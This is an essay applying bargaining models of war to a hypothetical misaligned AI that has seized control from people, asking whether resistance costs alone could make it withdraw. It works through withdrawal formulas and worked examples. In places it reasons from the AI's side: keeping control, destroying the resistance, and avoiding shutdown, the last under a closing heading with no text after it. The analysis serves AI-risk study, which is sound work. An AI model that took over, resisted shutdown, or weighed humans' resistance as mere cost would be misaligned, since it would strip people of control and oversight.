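# Could Costs Alone Make a Misaligned AI Give Up Control? Bargaining Theory and Withdrawal by a Unitary Actor

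## Why a ruler with no domestic audience might still leave: the question and the basic model

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. AI safety researchers worry that such a system, if capable enough, could take control of territory, industry or government from people. Studies that treat this as a bargaining problem have mostly focused on whether the two sides would fight, as Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. A different question is whether people who cannot defeat an AI already in control could still get it to leave by raising the costs of control.

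The end of the European empires is the obvious precedent for a ruler giving up control. The natural way to analyze such a withdrawal is with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists developed to explain why anyone fights when fighting is so costly.

### The colonial puzzle

In the late nineteenth century, industrial powers crushed most colonial resistance quickly. After 1945 they began to lose, usually without being beaten on the battlefield. Mack (1975) collected the cases in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000 men. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 there, but it gave up after a defeat at Dien Bien Phu that involved only 3% of them. In Algeria the French army broke the rebel organization in the capital, and the rebels never regained the military initiative, yet France abandoned the war within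 four years. None of these insurgents could invade the country they were fighting, and nothing material stopped the stronger side from sending more troops.

Mack's explanation is political. The war was total for the insurgents, but for the colonial power it was one of many projects competing for money and lives. Taxes, conscription and casualties turned voters, soldiers and parts of the governing elite against the war. Mack claims that direct losses, meaning dead troops and wrecked equipment, matter strategically "when, and only when" they turn into psychological and political costs at home. Merom (2003) likewise argued that states lose small wars at home, once a critical minority shifts the contest from the battlefield to public debate.

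Taken literally, Mack's "only when" implies that resistance to an AI would achieve little. A ruler's domestic audience is the people at home who can punish the ruler for a costly war. A single AI has no such audience, because nothing inside it could mutiny or vote it out. If opinion at home ended the colonial wars, resistance could not end an AI's rule in the same way.

That "if" is open to dispute. Arreguín-Toft (2001) agrees that frustrated publics or rival elites forced withdrawal in some conflicts but not others, and thinks the interaction of the two sides' strategies predicts outcomes better. Governments that don't answer to voters offer a more direct test, if some of them also left wars that cost too much.

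### Cost without dissent

Whatever the history shows, dissent may not be the only way costs can affect a decision. Mack's own account suggests another, because in it the war used up resources that other interests wanted. In a state, those interests belong to different people, who weigh the war against its alternatives through a political fight. A single decision-maker with more than one use for its resources faces the same comparison and can make it alone, just as the sole owner of a factory that loses money can close it without pressure from shareholders.

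A unitary actor decides as one mind with one set of goals and has no internal opposition that could change its course. The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability, so a 10% chance of 100 and a 90% chance of nothing has an expected value of 10. An expected-value maximizer picks the option with the highest expected value.

Such an agent ignores sunk costs, which it has already incurred and cannot recover, because they are the same whether it stays or leaves. It counts opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same resources, in full. Suppose an AI has spent 1,000 units on an occupation and needs another 50 to secure something worth 40. It should stop, regardless of the 1,000 already spent. If the thing is worth 60, it should still stop when the same 50 units would produce 70 somewhere else.

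In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models one such agent deciding whether to seize control in the first place. The agent seizes control only if the one-time cost is below a threshold. No one in the model objects to the seizure, so only the cost deters the agent.

The absence of domestic politics removes a source of pressure to withdraw, but it also removes a reason to fight. One familiar explanation of war is that leaders enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. An AI that is a unitary actor bears the losses itself, because whatever resistance destroys is something it could have used.

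Withdrawal here means giving up control while still able to fight on, so it excludes defeat. Resisters are the people who impose costs on the ruler to regain control. Withdrawal can be full or partial, with the ruler handing back some territory or functions and keeping the rest. It can also be temporary, because a ruler that left only to avoid the costs of staying has a reason to return when those costs fall. Even if costs alone can make a ruler withdraw, they may not secure lasting freedom for the resisters.

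### Fearon's bargaining model

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives the standard account of how costs affect two parties in conflict. It starts from the fact that wars recur even though they are costly. Both sides know in advance that they will lose lives and money by fighting, so both would have done better to agree at the start on whatever settlement the war ends in. Fearon therefore argues that an explanation of war must identify what prevented that agreement, and that showing each side expected to gain more than it would lose is not enough.

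Fearon deliberately left domestic politics out of his model, though he thought domestic mechanisms "very important empirically." He acknowledged in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate, if cumbersome, label for his subject. The model therefore cannot establish why France left Algeria, but it does describe how costs affect an actor with no internal politics, which is the case at issue here.

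In the model, two parties, A and B, dispute a prize they can divide in any proportion. A's share is *x*, between 0 and 1, and B's is 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount *k* and B an amount *m*, both greater than zero and in the same units as the prize.

- A's expected value from war is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *k*, which is *p* − *k*.
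- B's expected value from war is 1 − *p* − *m*.
- A prefers a deal to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *k*.
- B prefers a deal to war if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *m*, which rearranges to *x* less than *p* + *m*.

Both sides therefore prefer any division between *p* − *k* and *p* + *m* to war. The width of this bargaining range is *k* + *m*, the total cost of the war (less any part of the range that would fall below 0 or above 1), so the range exists whenever war has a cost.

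In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) gives a numerical version. Two sides, A and B, each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the prize. The winner would collect 0.8, so each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war. A will not accept less than 0.4, and neither will B, which leaves at most 0.6 for A. Any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting, and the width of that range, 0.2, equals the amount the war would have destroyed.

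If A is much stronger, with a 90% chance of winning, it expects 0.72 from war and B expects 0.08. The range for A's share then runs from 0.72 to 0.92, which is as wide as before. Relative strength determines where the range lies, and the cost of war determines how wide it is. Very unequal parties still have deals that both prefer to fighting, but the weaker one may get little from them.

A ruler that already controls everything sits at *x* = 1. In the even case, the resisters expect 0.4 from fighting and nothing from submission, so they fight. The ruler then expects 0.4, when it could have kept almost 0.6 by handing back slightly more than 0.4. It therefore has a reason to withdraw partially even without voters. Full withdrawal requires the ruler to expect less than zero from fighting. This is possible in Fearon's version, which subtracts the cost separately, so the ruler expects *p* − *k*.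 A ruler with even odds and a cost of 0.6 expects −0.1 from fighting and would rather hand over everything than continue, though it would still prefer a deal that let it keep something.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. The first is that there is a true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently. The second is that the prize is divisible. The third is that neither side is risk-seeking, so each finds half the prize for certain at least as good as a coin toss for all of it. This third assumption may not hold for an AI. An expected-value maximizer is neutral about gambles in its own payoffs, but not necessarily about gambles in territory or computing power. If it valued half the world's resources at far less than half the value of all of them, it would take the coin toss.

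*Causes of War*, a survey of this literature by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), restates the model with "two unitary actors" and also simplifies war to a single costly lottery that ends the dispute. But an occupation runs for years, and the ruler can quit in any of them, so the calculation has to include the cost per period and the value of what comes after leaving.

### How bargains fail

If a deal better than war always exists, something must keep the parties from reaching it. Fearon accepts two explanations and doubts a third.

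One reason two sides might fight instead of settling is private information. Suppose two players dispute $100 and war costs each of them $20. If both put their chances of winning at one half, each expects $30 from war, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. Sharing what they know honestly would fix this, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength or hiding it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight, and the Russians would have had little reason to believe it anyway.

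Whether the parties can avoid war depends partly on what they are hiding. Baliga and Sjöström separate secrets about preferences, such as how much a side minds the cost of fighting, from secrets about military strength. If only preferences are secret and there is no advantage to striking first, everyone would accept a division in proportion to strength, and a mediator could propose it. If strength itself is secret, there may be no procedure that guarantees peace. Strong parties will want more than weak ones, and weak parties will also claim to be strong unless doing so carries some risk of war.

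A unitary actor also lacks one way to make its threats and promises credible. A government can stake its standing with its own public on a threat or promise, and it loses some of that standing if it backs down. Fearon points out that this mechanism lies outside a purely unitary framework. An actor without a domestic audience has to rely on its reputation, expensive preparations or limited fighting.

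The other accepted explanation is the commitment problem, in which both sides want a deal but it fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon's leading case is a shift in power. A rising party cannot bind itself to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining party may fight now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. In Fearon's analysis, this can happen even if the declining party does not fear a later attack and both sides know each other's strength and motives perfectly. Concessions can themselves cause the shift in power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. A ruler considering retreat has the same worry about whatever it hands back.

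The doubtful explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided. Fearon finds this logically sound but mostly implausible, since parties can link one issue to another, take turns, draw lots or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Baliga and Sjöström cite the political scientist Robert Powell's point that a coin toss can allocate an indivisible object in theory, but the loser may not respect the result, which turns indivisibility into a commitment problem.

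### From states to AI

Goldstein applies this framework to AI and people, and argues that both main causes of bargaining failure would be unusually strong. AI benchmark scores don't show how likely an AI is to win a war, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Many people may assume that an AI can only ever be a tool, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. AI capabilities also keep growing, sometimes in jumps, which makes any bargain struck today hard to trust. Goldstein adds that the two sides would share few limits on fighting, because human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have neither.

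The opponent in this analysis could be one agent, a swarm of identical copies or a government of different AIs. A single agent is a unitary actor, and so is a swarm if its copies act as one. A government of AIs might have factions, which would bring back something like a domestic audience.

Goldstein limits the argument to AI of roughly human-level power, taken as a wide middle range, because strategic models "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills". The arithmetic above supports this limit. As one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger, its chance of winning approaches 1 and its own cost of fighting approaches zero, so the least it will accept approaches the whole prize. A deal may still be possible in theory, but it leaves the weaker side with almost nothing.

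How far the model applies therefore depends on what resisters can still do to the AI, and there are four positions on whether a ruling AI would leave. The first is that the model applies to an AI too, because a unitary actor leaves when holding on costs more than it is worth, whether or not it has a domestic audience. The second is that control might be worth far more to the AI than any cost resisters could impose. The third is that the AI might try to destroy the resistance, which would end the costs without giving up control. The fourth is that retreat is unsafe for the AI, because people who regained control could shut it down, and it might prefer even a ruinous occupation to that.

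## The case that costs alone can make a single decision-maker withdraw

An AI that holds a territory against resistance chooses in every period whether to fight on or leave. If it maximizes expected value, it leaves once leaving is worth more than fighting on, and a short formula gives the cost at which that happens.

### The withdrawal rule

Five quantities determine the choice:

- The running cost, *c*, is what resistance costs the ruler in each period, net of what it earns from contested control.
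- The prize, *V*, is what secure, uncontested control is worth to the ruler.
- The retreat value, *W*, is what the ruler expects to have after withdrawing, including the best other use of its resources.
- The chance that the ruler ends the resistance in a given period is *q*.
- The discount factor, *b*, converts later payoffs into present ones. If *b* is 0.95, one unit next period is worth 0.95 units now.

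Let *F* be the value of fighting on. The ruler pays *c* this period. With chance *q* it wins and gains *V*. With chance 1 − *q* the resistance survives and the ruler faces the same decision one period later, which is worth *bF* today. So:

*F* = *qV* − *c* + *b*(1 − *q*)*F*

Collecting the *F* terms gives:

*F* = (*qV* − *c*) / (1 − *b*(1 − *q*))

The ruler leaves when *F* is below *W*. Setting the two equal and solving for *c* gives the breaking cost, the running cost above which withdrawing is worth more than fighting on:

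*c\** = *qV* − *W*(1 − *b*(1 − *q*))

Fighting for one more period brings an expected gain of *qV*, but the ruler gives up *W* now for only a chance of having it later. The second term is the value lost by doing so. If the running cost exceeds the gain minus this loss, the ruler should withdraw.

Suppose a ruler is fighting for a prize worth 100, with a 5% chance of victory per period, a discount factor of 0.95 and a running cost of 3 per period. Fighting on is worth (5 − 3) / 0.0975, or about 20.5. A ruler that would have nothing after leaving keeps fighting, as it would at any running cost below 5. A ruler that would have 30 after leaving withdraws, because fighting on is worth less than 30 to it whenever the running cost is above about 2.1.

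The second ruler leaves a war that it would almost certainly win if it kept fighting, because victory would come too late and cost too much. With a 5% chance of winning in each period, victory would take an average of 20 periods and 60 units of cost. Resisters can therefore get a ruler to withdraw without convincing it that it will lose.

They may not need to do more damage either. If they become harder to find and the chance of victory halves to 2.5% per period, the breaking cost for a ruler with nothing to retreat to falls from 5 to 2.5, so the same running cost of 3 is now enough to make it leave.

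The rule assumes that the resisters cannot defeat the ruler, don't tire, and never return if they lose. If the resisters could also give up, the problem would become a contest of endurance, which needs a different model.

### Past losses and other opportunities

Past spending is a sunk cost, so it isn't in the formula. A maximizer therefore wouldn't withdraw just because it had already lost a lot. Past losses matter only as evidence, for example if they show that victory is less likely than the ruler thought. Whether current language models reason this way is an empirical question.

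A unitary actor has no domestic politics, which removes another reason to keep fighting. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on why wars occur, points out that a ruler who expects to lose office may prefer to gamble on war.

Opportunity cost enters through *W*. The retreat value of 30 in the example could come from other uses of the resources that the war ties up, rather than from a peace settlement. If those resources could earn 1.5 units per period elsewhere, that income would be worth 1.5 / (1 − 0.95) = 30. To avoid double counting, *c* should include only what the war uses up, and *V* should include whatever the ruler can do with its resources after winning.

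Patience usually makes withdrawal less likely. Suppose secure control yields 5 units per period and the alternative yields 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the prize is worth 100 and the retreat value is 30, as before, and the breaking cost is about 2.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the prize is worth 500, the retreat value is 150, and the breaking cost rises to about 16. An AI that expected to last for centuries might well be this patient, and resisters would then have to impose almost eight times the cost to make it withdraw.

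### Why withdrawal needs news

If the five quantities stay the same and the ruler knows them, it makes the same decision in every period, so it either leaves at once or never leaves. The rule alone therefore cannot explain a war like France's in Algeria, which the stronger side fought for years and then abandoned.

A ruler that foresaw everything, including its luck in each battle, would not start a war that it was going to quit, because it would suffer the losses of fighting and end up with a retreat value it could have had at the start. So a ruler usually withdraws only after learning something that lowers its estimate of *F* or raises its estimate of *W*.

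There are exceptions. A ruler that knows the odds of success but not the outcome may plan to quit if an early attack fails. An attack with a 50% chance of success can be worth trying once even if every later attack would be hopeless, and its failure is then the new information that leads the ruler to quit. Contested control can also be worth holding for a time, so a ruler might take the benefits and leave when resistance becomes too costly, as it had expected to.

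Strategic interaction between two sides can produce another exception to the claim that a decision-maker withdraws only after learning something new. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, shows that completely informed states may fight a costly war even if the fighting benefits neither of them and both would prefer some other settlement to the one they eventually reach. The claim is therefore safest for a single decision-maker facing fixed odds.

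### A ruler that learns it is facing strong resistance

Suppose the ruler doesn't know how strong the resistance is. In each period, the ruler has a 20% chance of ending the resistance if it is weak and a 1% chance if it is strong. The ruler starts out thinking the two are equally likely, so its expected chance of victory in the first period is 10.5%. The prize is worth 100, the running cost is 5 and the retreat value is zero.

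In the first period the ruler expects to gain 10.5 at a cost of 5, so it fights. Each period that the resistance survives is evidence that it is strong. A weak resistance would survive seven periods with probability 0.8⁷ (about 21%), and a strong one with probability 0.99⁷ (about 93%). After seven periods without victory, the ruler should therefore lower its estimate of the chance that the resistance is weak from 50% to about 18%.

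The ruler's expected chance of victory is now about 4.5%. Fighting for another period would bring an expected gain of 4.5 at a cost of 5, so the ruler quits. After six periods, the expected gain was still 5.1, which exceeded the cost. The ruler only has to look one period ahead because its estimate can only get worse while the war continues.

By then it has spent 35 units, but it leaves because it has learned that the resistance is strong. If it had learned this from a reliable report on the first day, it would have left without spending anything.

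Higher running costs make the ruler quit on less evidence:

| Running cost per period | What the ruler does |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never leaves |
| 2 | Leaves after 14 periods without victory |
| 5 | Leaves after 7 periods without victory |
| 8 | Leaves after 3 periods without victory |
| 11 | Leaves at once |

Raising the value of retreat has a similar effect. With a running cost of 5 and a discount factor of 0.95, the ruler leaves after five periods if retreat is worth 10 instead of zero.

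The ruler can mistakenly abandon a war that was worth continuing. A weak resistance has a 21% chance of surviving for seven periods, and if it does, the ruler withdraws, so resisters can benefit from seeming stronger than they are.

A large enough prize also makes this learning irrelevant. If control is worth 1,000, even a 1% chance of victory each period is worth 10, which is more than the running cost of 5. The ruler therefore never quits, even once it is certain that the resistance is strong. In this example, the same is true for any prize above 500, and an AI might value control at far more than that.

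### War as a source of information

The example is a simple version of a theory of how wars end. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe how political scientists came to see war as a failure of bargaining rather than a pursuit of victory. This view left open how two sides that failed to agree before a war manage to agree later. In *Bargaining and War*, Wagner (2000) pointed out that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop, although they could continue. Wagner concluded that fighting must be part of the bargaining, and that a theory of war has to explain why states need to fight before they agree.

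One answer is that fighting reveals information that each side had reason to hide. Filson and Werner argued in 2002 that if hidden information leads to war, then "fighting the war can lead to peace" by revealing it (quoted in Fey 2015, *Learning to Fight*).

Slantchev's lecture notes give an exact condition under which disagreement about strength makes war unavoidable. Suppose side A would have a 90% chance of winning if it is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. A is 90% sure that it is strong, but side B puts the probability at only 20%. The gap between their beliefs, 0.7, times the difference that A's strength makes to its chance of winning, 0.6, is 0.42. If war would cost the two sides less than 42% of the prize in total, no division satisfies both. Fighting narrows the gap between their beliefs, and the more war costs, the less the gap has to narrow before they can agree, just as a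 higher running cost made the ruler in the table leave sooner.

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models how the learning happens. Two states fight a series of battles over military objectives, and one doesn't know its chance of winning each battle. It learns from the results, which the enemy cannot fake but which depend partly on luck, and from the offers the enemy makes and rejects. In the main result, where both sides care enough about the future, a weak enemy accepts the first offer and a moderately strong one makes an acceptable counteroffer. A strong enemy makes an offer it knows will be rejected and keeps fighting to prove its strength. If both sides know the balance of power from the start, they settle immediately.

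Slantchev concludes that fighting stops being useful once it reveals no new information. The two sides need to agree only on how likely each outcome is, not on who would win. This is consistent with the case of the ruler that leaves a war it would eventually win.

How long the learning takes depends on what one side doesn't know about the other. Powell (2004), in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, treats war as a costly process in which either state may collapse, and allows for uncertainty about either the cost of fighting or the balance of power. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, use a similar model to calculate how long wars would last. In it, a government makes offers to a rebel group that may be weak or strong. If the government is unsure only about how much the rebels mind the cost of fighting, war is short. In one example, it lasts less than two months on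 average and three months at most when offers are monthly, and three days at most when they are daily.

If the secret is military strength, war can last for years. Fearon and Jin consider rebels who cannot overthrow the government but may be impossible to crush. In one of their examples, the government starts out 75% sure that the rebels are weak. Weak rebels would take three years on average to defeat. The resulting wars last 3.4 years on average and can last almost nine. About 69% end in a deal and the rest in a government victory.

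An offer good enough for strong rebels is more than the government would want to give weak ones. If weak rebels accepted it, the government would regret the deal and might go back to war. When nothing can bind the government to its offers, it may go for a long time without making a serious one, then suddenly make one that the rebels are sure to accept. An AI that showed no sign of compromise for years might therefore still compromise later.

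Fearon and Jin's March 2021 draft gives the Taliban, who were fighting a NATO-backed government, as an example of rebels with essentially no chance of overthrowing the government they fight. The Taliban took Kabul five months later, as American forces were leaving. Rebels who cannot defeat a government and its allies by force may still outlast the allies.

Learning does not always bring peace closer in Fey's model, where a state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing its chance of winning and initially considers every chance equally likely. If war would cost the two sides 10% of the prize in total, the probability of war is 90%. After one piece of bad news the state demands less, but the probability of war rises to 96%, because the enemy is now more likely to be strong enough to reject even the smaller demand. Enough information eventually removes the risk, but a moderate amount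 can increase it. Fey also reports mixed evidence from real wars. One study of battle data found little evidence that battles end wars by revealing information, while another found preliminary evidence that less uncertainty means less conflict.

Fey's result is less of a problem for full withdrawal than for a negotiated peace. The result depends on one side making a demand that the other can refuse, and a ruler that leaves doesn't need anyone to accept an offer. But if the ruler wants to keep some territory or income, it has to make demands, and bad news could then lead to more fighting.

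Uncertainty about goals may be harder to resolve. *Slow to Learn*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, considers bargaining when one side doesn't know how much the other wants to conquer it, and finds that the usual convergence fails if the two sides bargain while they fight. People fighting a misaligned AI would probably be in this position. Even if the AI learned how strong they were, they might not learn what it would settle for.

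### Barnett's case for compromise

Some people expect a misaligned AI to prefer compromise well before it has fought for years. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, has argued this at length, and his exchange with Wei Dai partly inspired Goldstein's paper on war between AI and humanity.

Barnett thinks an AI can benefit from living peacefully with people even if it doesn't share their values. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work for wages and buy them. If it was much more productive than people, it could become very rich without breaking the law. Trying to take over would be wasteful and could get it destroyed. Barnett therefore expects compromise to be the better option for most agents with unusual goals, unless an agent is vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including all other AIs.

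In the withdrawal rule, this is mostly a claim that *W* is high. If peaceful trade would give the AI 60 in the original example, its breaking cost falls to about −0.85. The AI would then leave even if resistance cost it nothing, unless contested control earned a profit of at least 0.85 per period. Resisters could achieve a lot without doing any damage, by improving what the AI can expect from peace.

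The argument is stronger as a reason not to seize control than as a reason to give it up. Suppose control is worth 60 to an AI after the expected costs of resistance, peaceful trade is worth 30, and a takeover would cost 40. The AI shouldn't attempt the takeover, because it would net 20, which is less than the 30 from trade. But if it has already taken over, perhaps because it underestimated the cost, the 40 is sunk. It now compares 60 with 30 and keeps control. Ignoring sunk costs helps resisters when an AI is losing, but here it favors keeping control.

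An AI that already rules is also closer to Barnett's exception than one still deciding whether to rebel. The value of peaceful trade depends on institutions that would protect the AI's property after it gave up control, and a ruling AI may have dismantled those institutions or may not trust them.

Thompson (2025) uses economic theory to argue that even a superintelligent AI that wants as much as it can get would often not take everything. If people can flee to rival AIs, competition limits what each AI takes. If a single AI has a monopoly, it has a stake in how much people produce, so, like a rational autocrat, it doesn't plunder them. If it has no long-term stake, people can threaten to withhold future output, which gives it a reason to trade.

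People are worse off in each of these cases than in the one before. The monopolist is the closest to a unitary ruler, and Thompson predicts that it will restrain itself. But an AI that taxes people lightly because ruined people produce less is still in control. Thompson's argument therefore supports the idea that costs affect a ruler with no domestic audience, but not that they would make it leave.

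### An AI with little left to learn

If an AI would withdraw only after learning something new, a very well-informed AI might never withdraw. It could estimate a resistance's strength from surveillance and simulation rather than by fighting. Fearon notes in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that fully rational parties can also learn about the odds from each other's behavior in negotiations, which should lead to a quick settlement. The AI would then have less to learn from a long war.

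But costs still matter to a better-informed ruler, even though the information changes when it leaves. Suppose the ruler in the learning example knew the strength of the resistance from the start. If the resistance was strong, the ruler would leave at once, because it would expect to gain only 1 per period at a cost of 5. If it was weak, the ruler would expect to gain 20 per period and never leave. A strong resistance would therefore avoid seven periods of war, while a weak one would lose its 21% chance of outlasting the ruler by luck. Slantchev's model of wartime negotiations shows the same pattern: uncertainty helps weak opponents and hurts strong ones.

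It's also not clear that intelligence would remove the uncertainty. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* argues that being highly capable may not be enough for AI systems to avoid conflicts that are costly by their own standards. One difficulty is that opponents have reasons to hide what they can do. In 1950 the United States used reconnaissance flights, intelligence from Beijing and reports from allies to judge whether China would enter the Korean War. It found no sign that China would, but China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, marching at night.

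Slantchev's lecture notes explain that showing those troops would probably have kept the Americans out of the North, but would also have exposed the troops to American air power. Resisters would have the same problem with an AI. The evidence most likely to persuade it to leave, such as the size of their networks and stockpiles, is also the information it would need to destroy them. Some of the relevant information may not exist yet, because people often don't know how much hardship they will accept until they face it.

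The objection is strongest against resisters whose strength the AI estimated correctly before it took control. If it expected a running cost of 5 and took over anyway, a running cost of 5 won't make it leave unless something else has changed. To drive it out, resisters would have to cost it more or survive longer than it expected, or still be fighting when it found a better use for its resources.

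## The case that control is worth more than any cost resisters can impose

The breaking cost rises with the value of control. Resisters can't destroy more than the AI has, but the AI may hope to gain far more than that from control. If so, no damage they could do would outweigh the value of control.

Suppose an AI expects control of Earth to lead to resources worth a million years of its current output. It has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the resistance each year, and it has nothing to retreat to. By the withdrawal rule, its breaking cost is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 years of current output for every year of fighting. Resisters who destroyed everything the AI produced would impose only a thousandth of that cost.

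An AI would value control this highly only if it had certain kinds of goals, was patient enough to care about the distant future, and expected to lose most of that future by giving it up.

### Satiable and open-ended goals

A satiable goal is one that limited resources can fully satisfy. If an AI wants only to keep one computer running and a single power station is enough for that, a continent is worth no more to it than the power station. If it could keep the power station after leaving, its retreat value would be close to the value of controlling the whole continent, and even a small running cost could make it leave.

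With diminishing returns, each extra unit of resources helps less than the one before, so the prize keeps growing with the resources at stake, but more and more slowly. With an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, the thousandth factory is worth as much as the first, so the prize grows in proportion to the resources.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI's goals would probably be insatiable overall. If an AI has many goals, a single one that it can never fully satisfy is enough to make the whole set insatiable. People, for example, want a limited amount of oxygen but will go on wanting to improve the world. Even an AI that wanted only a red car could spend more resources making sure that the car was red and building defenses against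 anyone who might repaint it.

This is a good reason to expect an AI to want more, but a weaker reason to expect it to sacrifice much to get it. If the AI is already 99.9999% sure that the car is red, all the resources in the universe can add at most one part in a million to its confidence. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, an AI's satisfaction from wealth *w* is 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which reaches 99.3% of its maximum at $500. Once it had $500, the AI would take a further billion dollars if they were free, but it wouldn't accept a 1% risk of losing the $500 to get them.

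Diminishing returns matter most when fighting risks something the AI could keep by leaving. Suppose it can retreat with 60 units of resources or fight on for an even chance of 150 or nothing. An AI with an open-ended goal would fight, because the gamble yields 75 units on average. If the AI instead valued resources at their square root, it would leave, because a certain 60 units would be worth 7.7 to it and the gamble only 6.1. Both AIs would fight if fighting on guaranteed them 75 units.

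Diminishing returns also make damage matter less to the AI. If Thornley's AI had $2,000 and resisters destroyed half of it, its satisfaction would fall by less than 0.01%. To influence a rich AI of this kind, resisters would need to threaten its last few hundred dollars.

An open-ended goal has the opposite effect on both sides of the comparison, because every unit the AI loses matters as much as every unit it gains. The objection is powerful because there might be so much to gain. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that the expansion of space puts everything more than 16.5 billion light years away permanently out of reach of anything leaving Earth now. Less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe are inside that limit, if the standard model of cosmology is right. The possible gain is therefore finite, but it still includes billions of galaxies, and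 resisters on one planet could destroy almost none of it.

### What people must be able to destroy

Mohseni models how much leverage people would need to get an acceptable settlement from an AI. The two sides divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The result depends on four quantities:

- Capability, *κ*, is how much the AI produces of whatever it wants from each unit of resources.
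- Independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its output the AI could still produce without human labor, institutions and infrastructure. At 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- The imposable cost, *γ*, is the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity.
- The needed share, *x*ₕ, is the share of resources that would make people as well off as they were before AI.

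Before AI, people had all the resources but could do less with them. If AI makes resources *s* times as productive when people use them, people need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as before. For example, if resources become ten times as productive, people need a tenth of them.

A fully independent AI that doesn't care about people produces *κ*(1 − *γ*) if bargaining fails and *κ*(1 − *x*) if it gives people a share *x*. It prefers the settlement only when *x* is less than *γ*. People are better off than before AI only when *x* is more than *x*ₕ. Both conditions can hold only if *γ* is greater than *x*ₕ. If *x*ₕ is a tenth, for example, people must be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output.

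An AI that still depends on people has a second reason to share resources with them. Its dependence, 1 − *θ*, adds to their leverage, at least if the AI can't get the same help elsewhere. If people supply 5% of its output and could destroy another 6%, their total leverage is 11%, which is enough to secure a tenth of the resources, provided that a tenth also keeps human labor and institutions going. The threat to withhold future output in Thompson's *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* is leverage of this kind and would not work on a fully independent AI.

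Capability multiplies the AI's output both with and without a deal, so it affects the comparison only indirectly, by changing the share of output that people can threaten. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 units and people could destroy 200 of them, a threat of 20%. If people need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, any share between 10% and 20% would suit both sides. If output grows to 10,000 units and people can still destroy only 200, the threat falls to 2%. The AI won't offer more than that, so no deal can give people the tenth they need. Mohseni therefore recommends agreeing on terms early, while people still have leverage.

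Mohseni assumes that the threat shrinks in this way and doesn't derive it from the model. Whether the threat shrinks depends on how the AI grows. If the AI builds ten times as many factories and resisters can still reach only the original ones, the threat falls from 20% to 2%. If the AI instead makes each factory ten times as productive, resisters who can wreck a fifth of the factories can still destroy a fifth of the output. Higher productivity alone doesn't weaken a threat to physical resources, so the AI would also need to spread out or defend itself better.

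People might also need a smaller share of resources as technology improves. If resources became a hundred times as productive in human hands, people would need only 1% of them, and the 2% threat would be enough. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only so far. Housing eight billion people at the density of Bangladesh, for example, would take about 4% of Earth's land, not counting farms. But if an AI had spread to other planets, that land would be a tiny fraction of its resources. The share people need could then keep falling, although their ability to do damage might fall even faster.

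The result also depends on the AI's goals. Mohseni's formula assumes that output rises in proportion to resources. If it rose with their square root instead, giving up a tenth of the resources would reduce the AI's output by only 5.1%, so the threat of a slightly larger loss would be enough to secure that tenth. If nine-tenths of the resources satisfied the AI completely, the threat of any loss, however small, would be enough.

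Mohseni tested how much the results depend on open-ended goals by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. When the value the AI got from resources grew with its capability, in 42% of cases people did better than before AI only if the AI was almost perfectly aligned with them. When that value didn't grow, no case required near-perfect alignment. The percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities. But they show that the most pessimistic results depend on an assumption about what the AI wants.

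### A settlement is not a withdrawal

Mohseni asks whether a settlement could make people as well off as they were before AI, not whether an AI would give up control. An AI could meet that standard by supporting people generously while still ruling them. It could also withdraw from a territory but fail the standard by leaving the people there poorer than before.

Resisters who fall short of Mohseni's standard still have some leverage. With a 2% threat, the AI would rather give up 1% of the resources than fight, and people who currently control nothing may prefer that too.

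In the model, it is impossible for the AI to give up all its resources, because it would have nothing left. Complete withdrawal from one territory is easier. If the territory holds 5% of the AI's resources and resistance there would cost it 6% of its total output, the AI should leave. Resisters can't reach 6% by destroying the territory alone, since that would cost the AI only 5%. They would also have to do damage elsewhere or force the AI to spend heavily on defense.

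Like Fearon's model, this one treats conflict as a single event. Losing 2% of output every year indefinitely, when giving up 1% would end the losses, is a much stronger reason to settle than a minor, one-time loss of 2%.

### How much is escaping shutdown worth?

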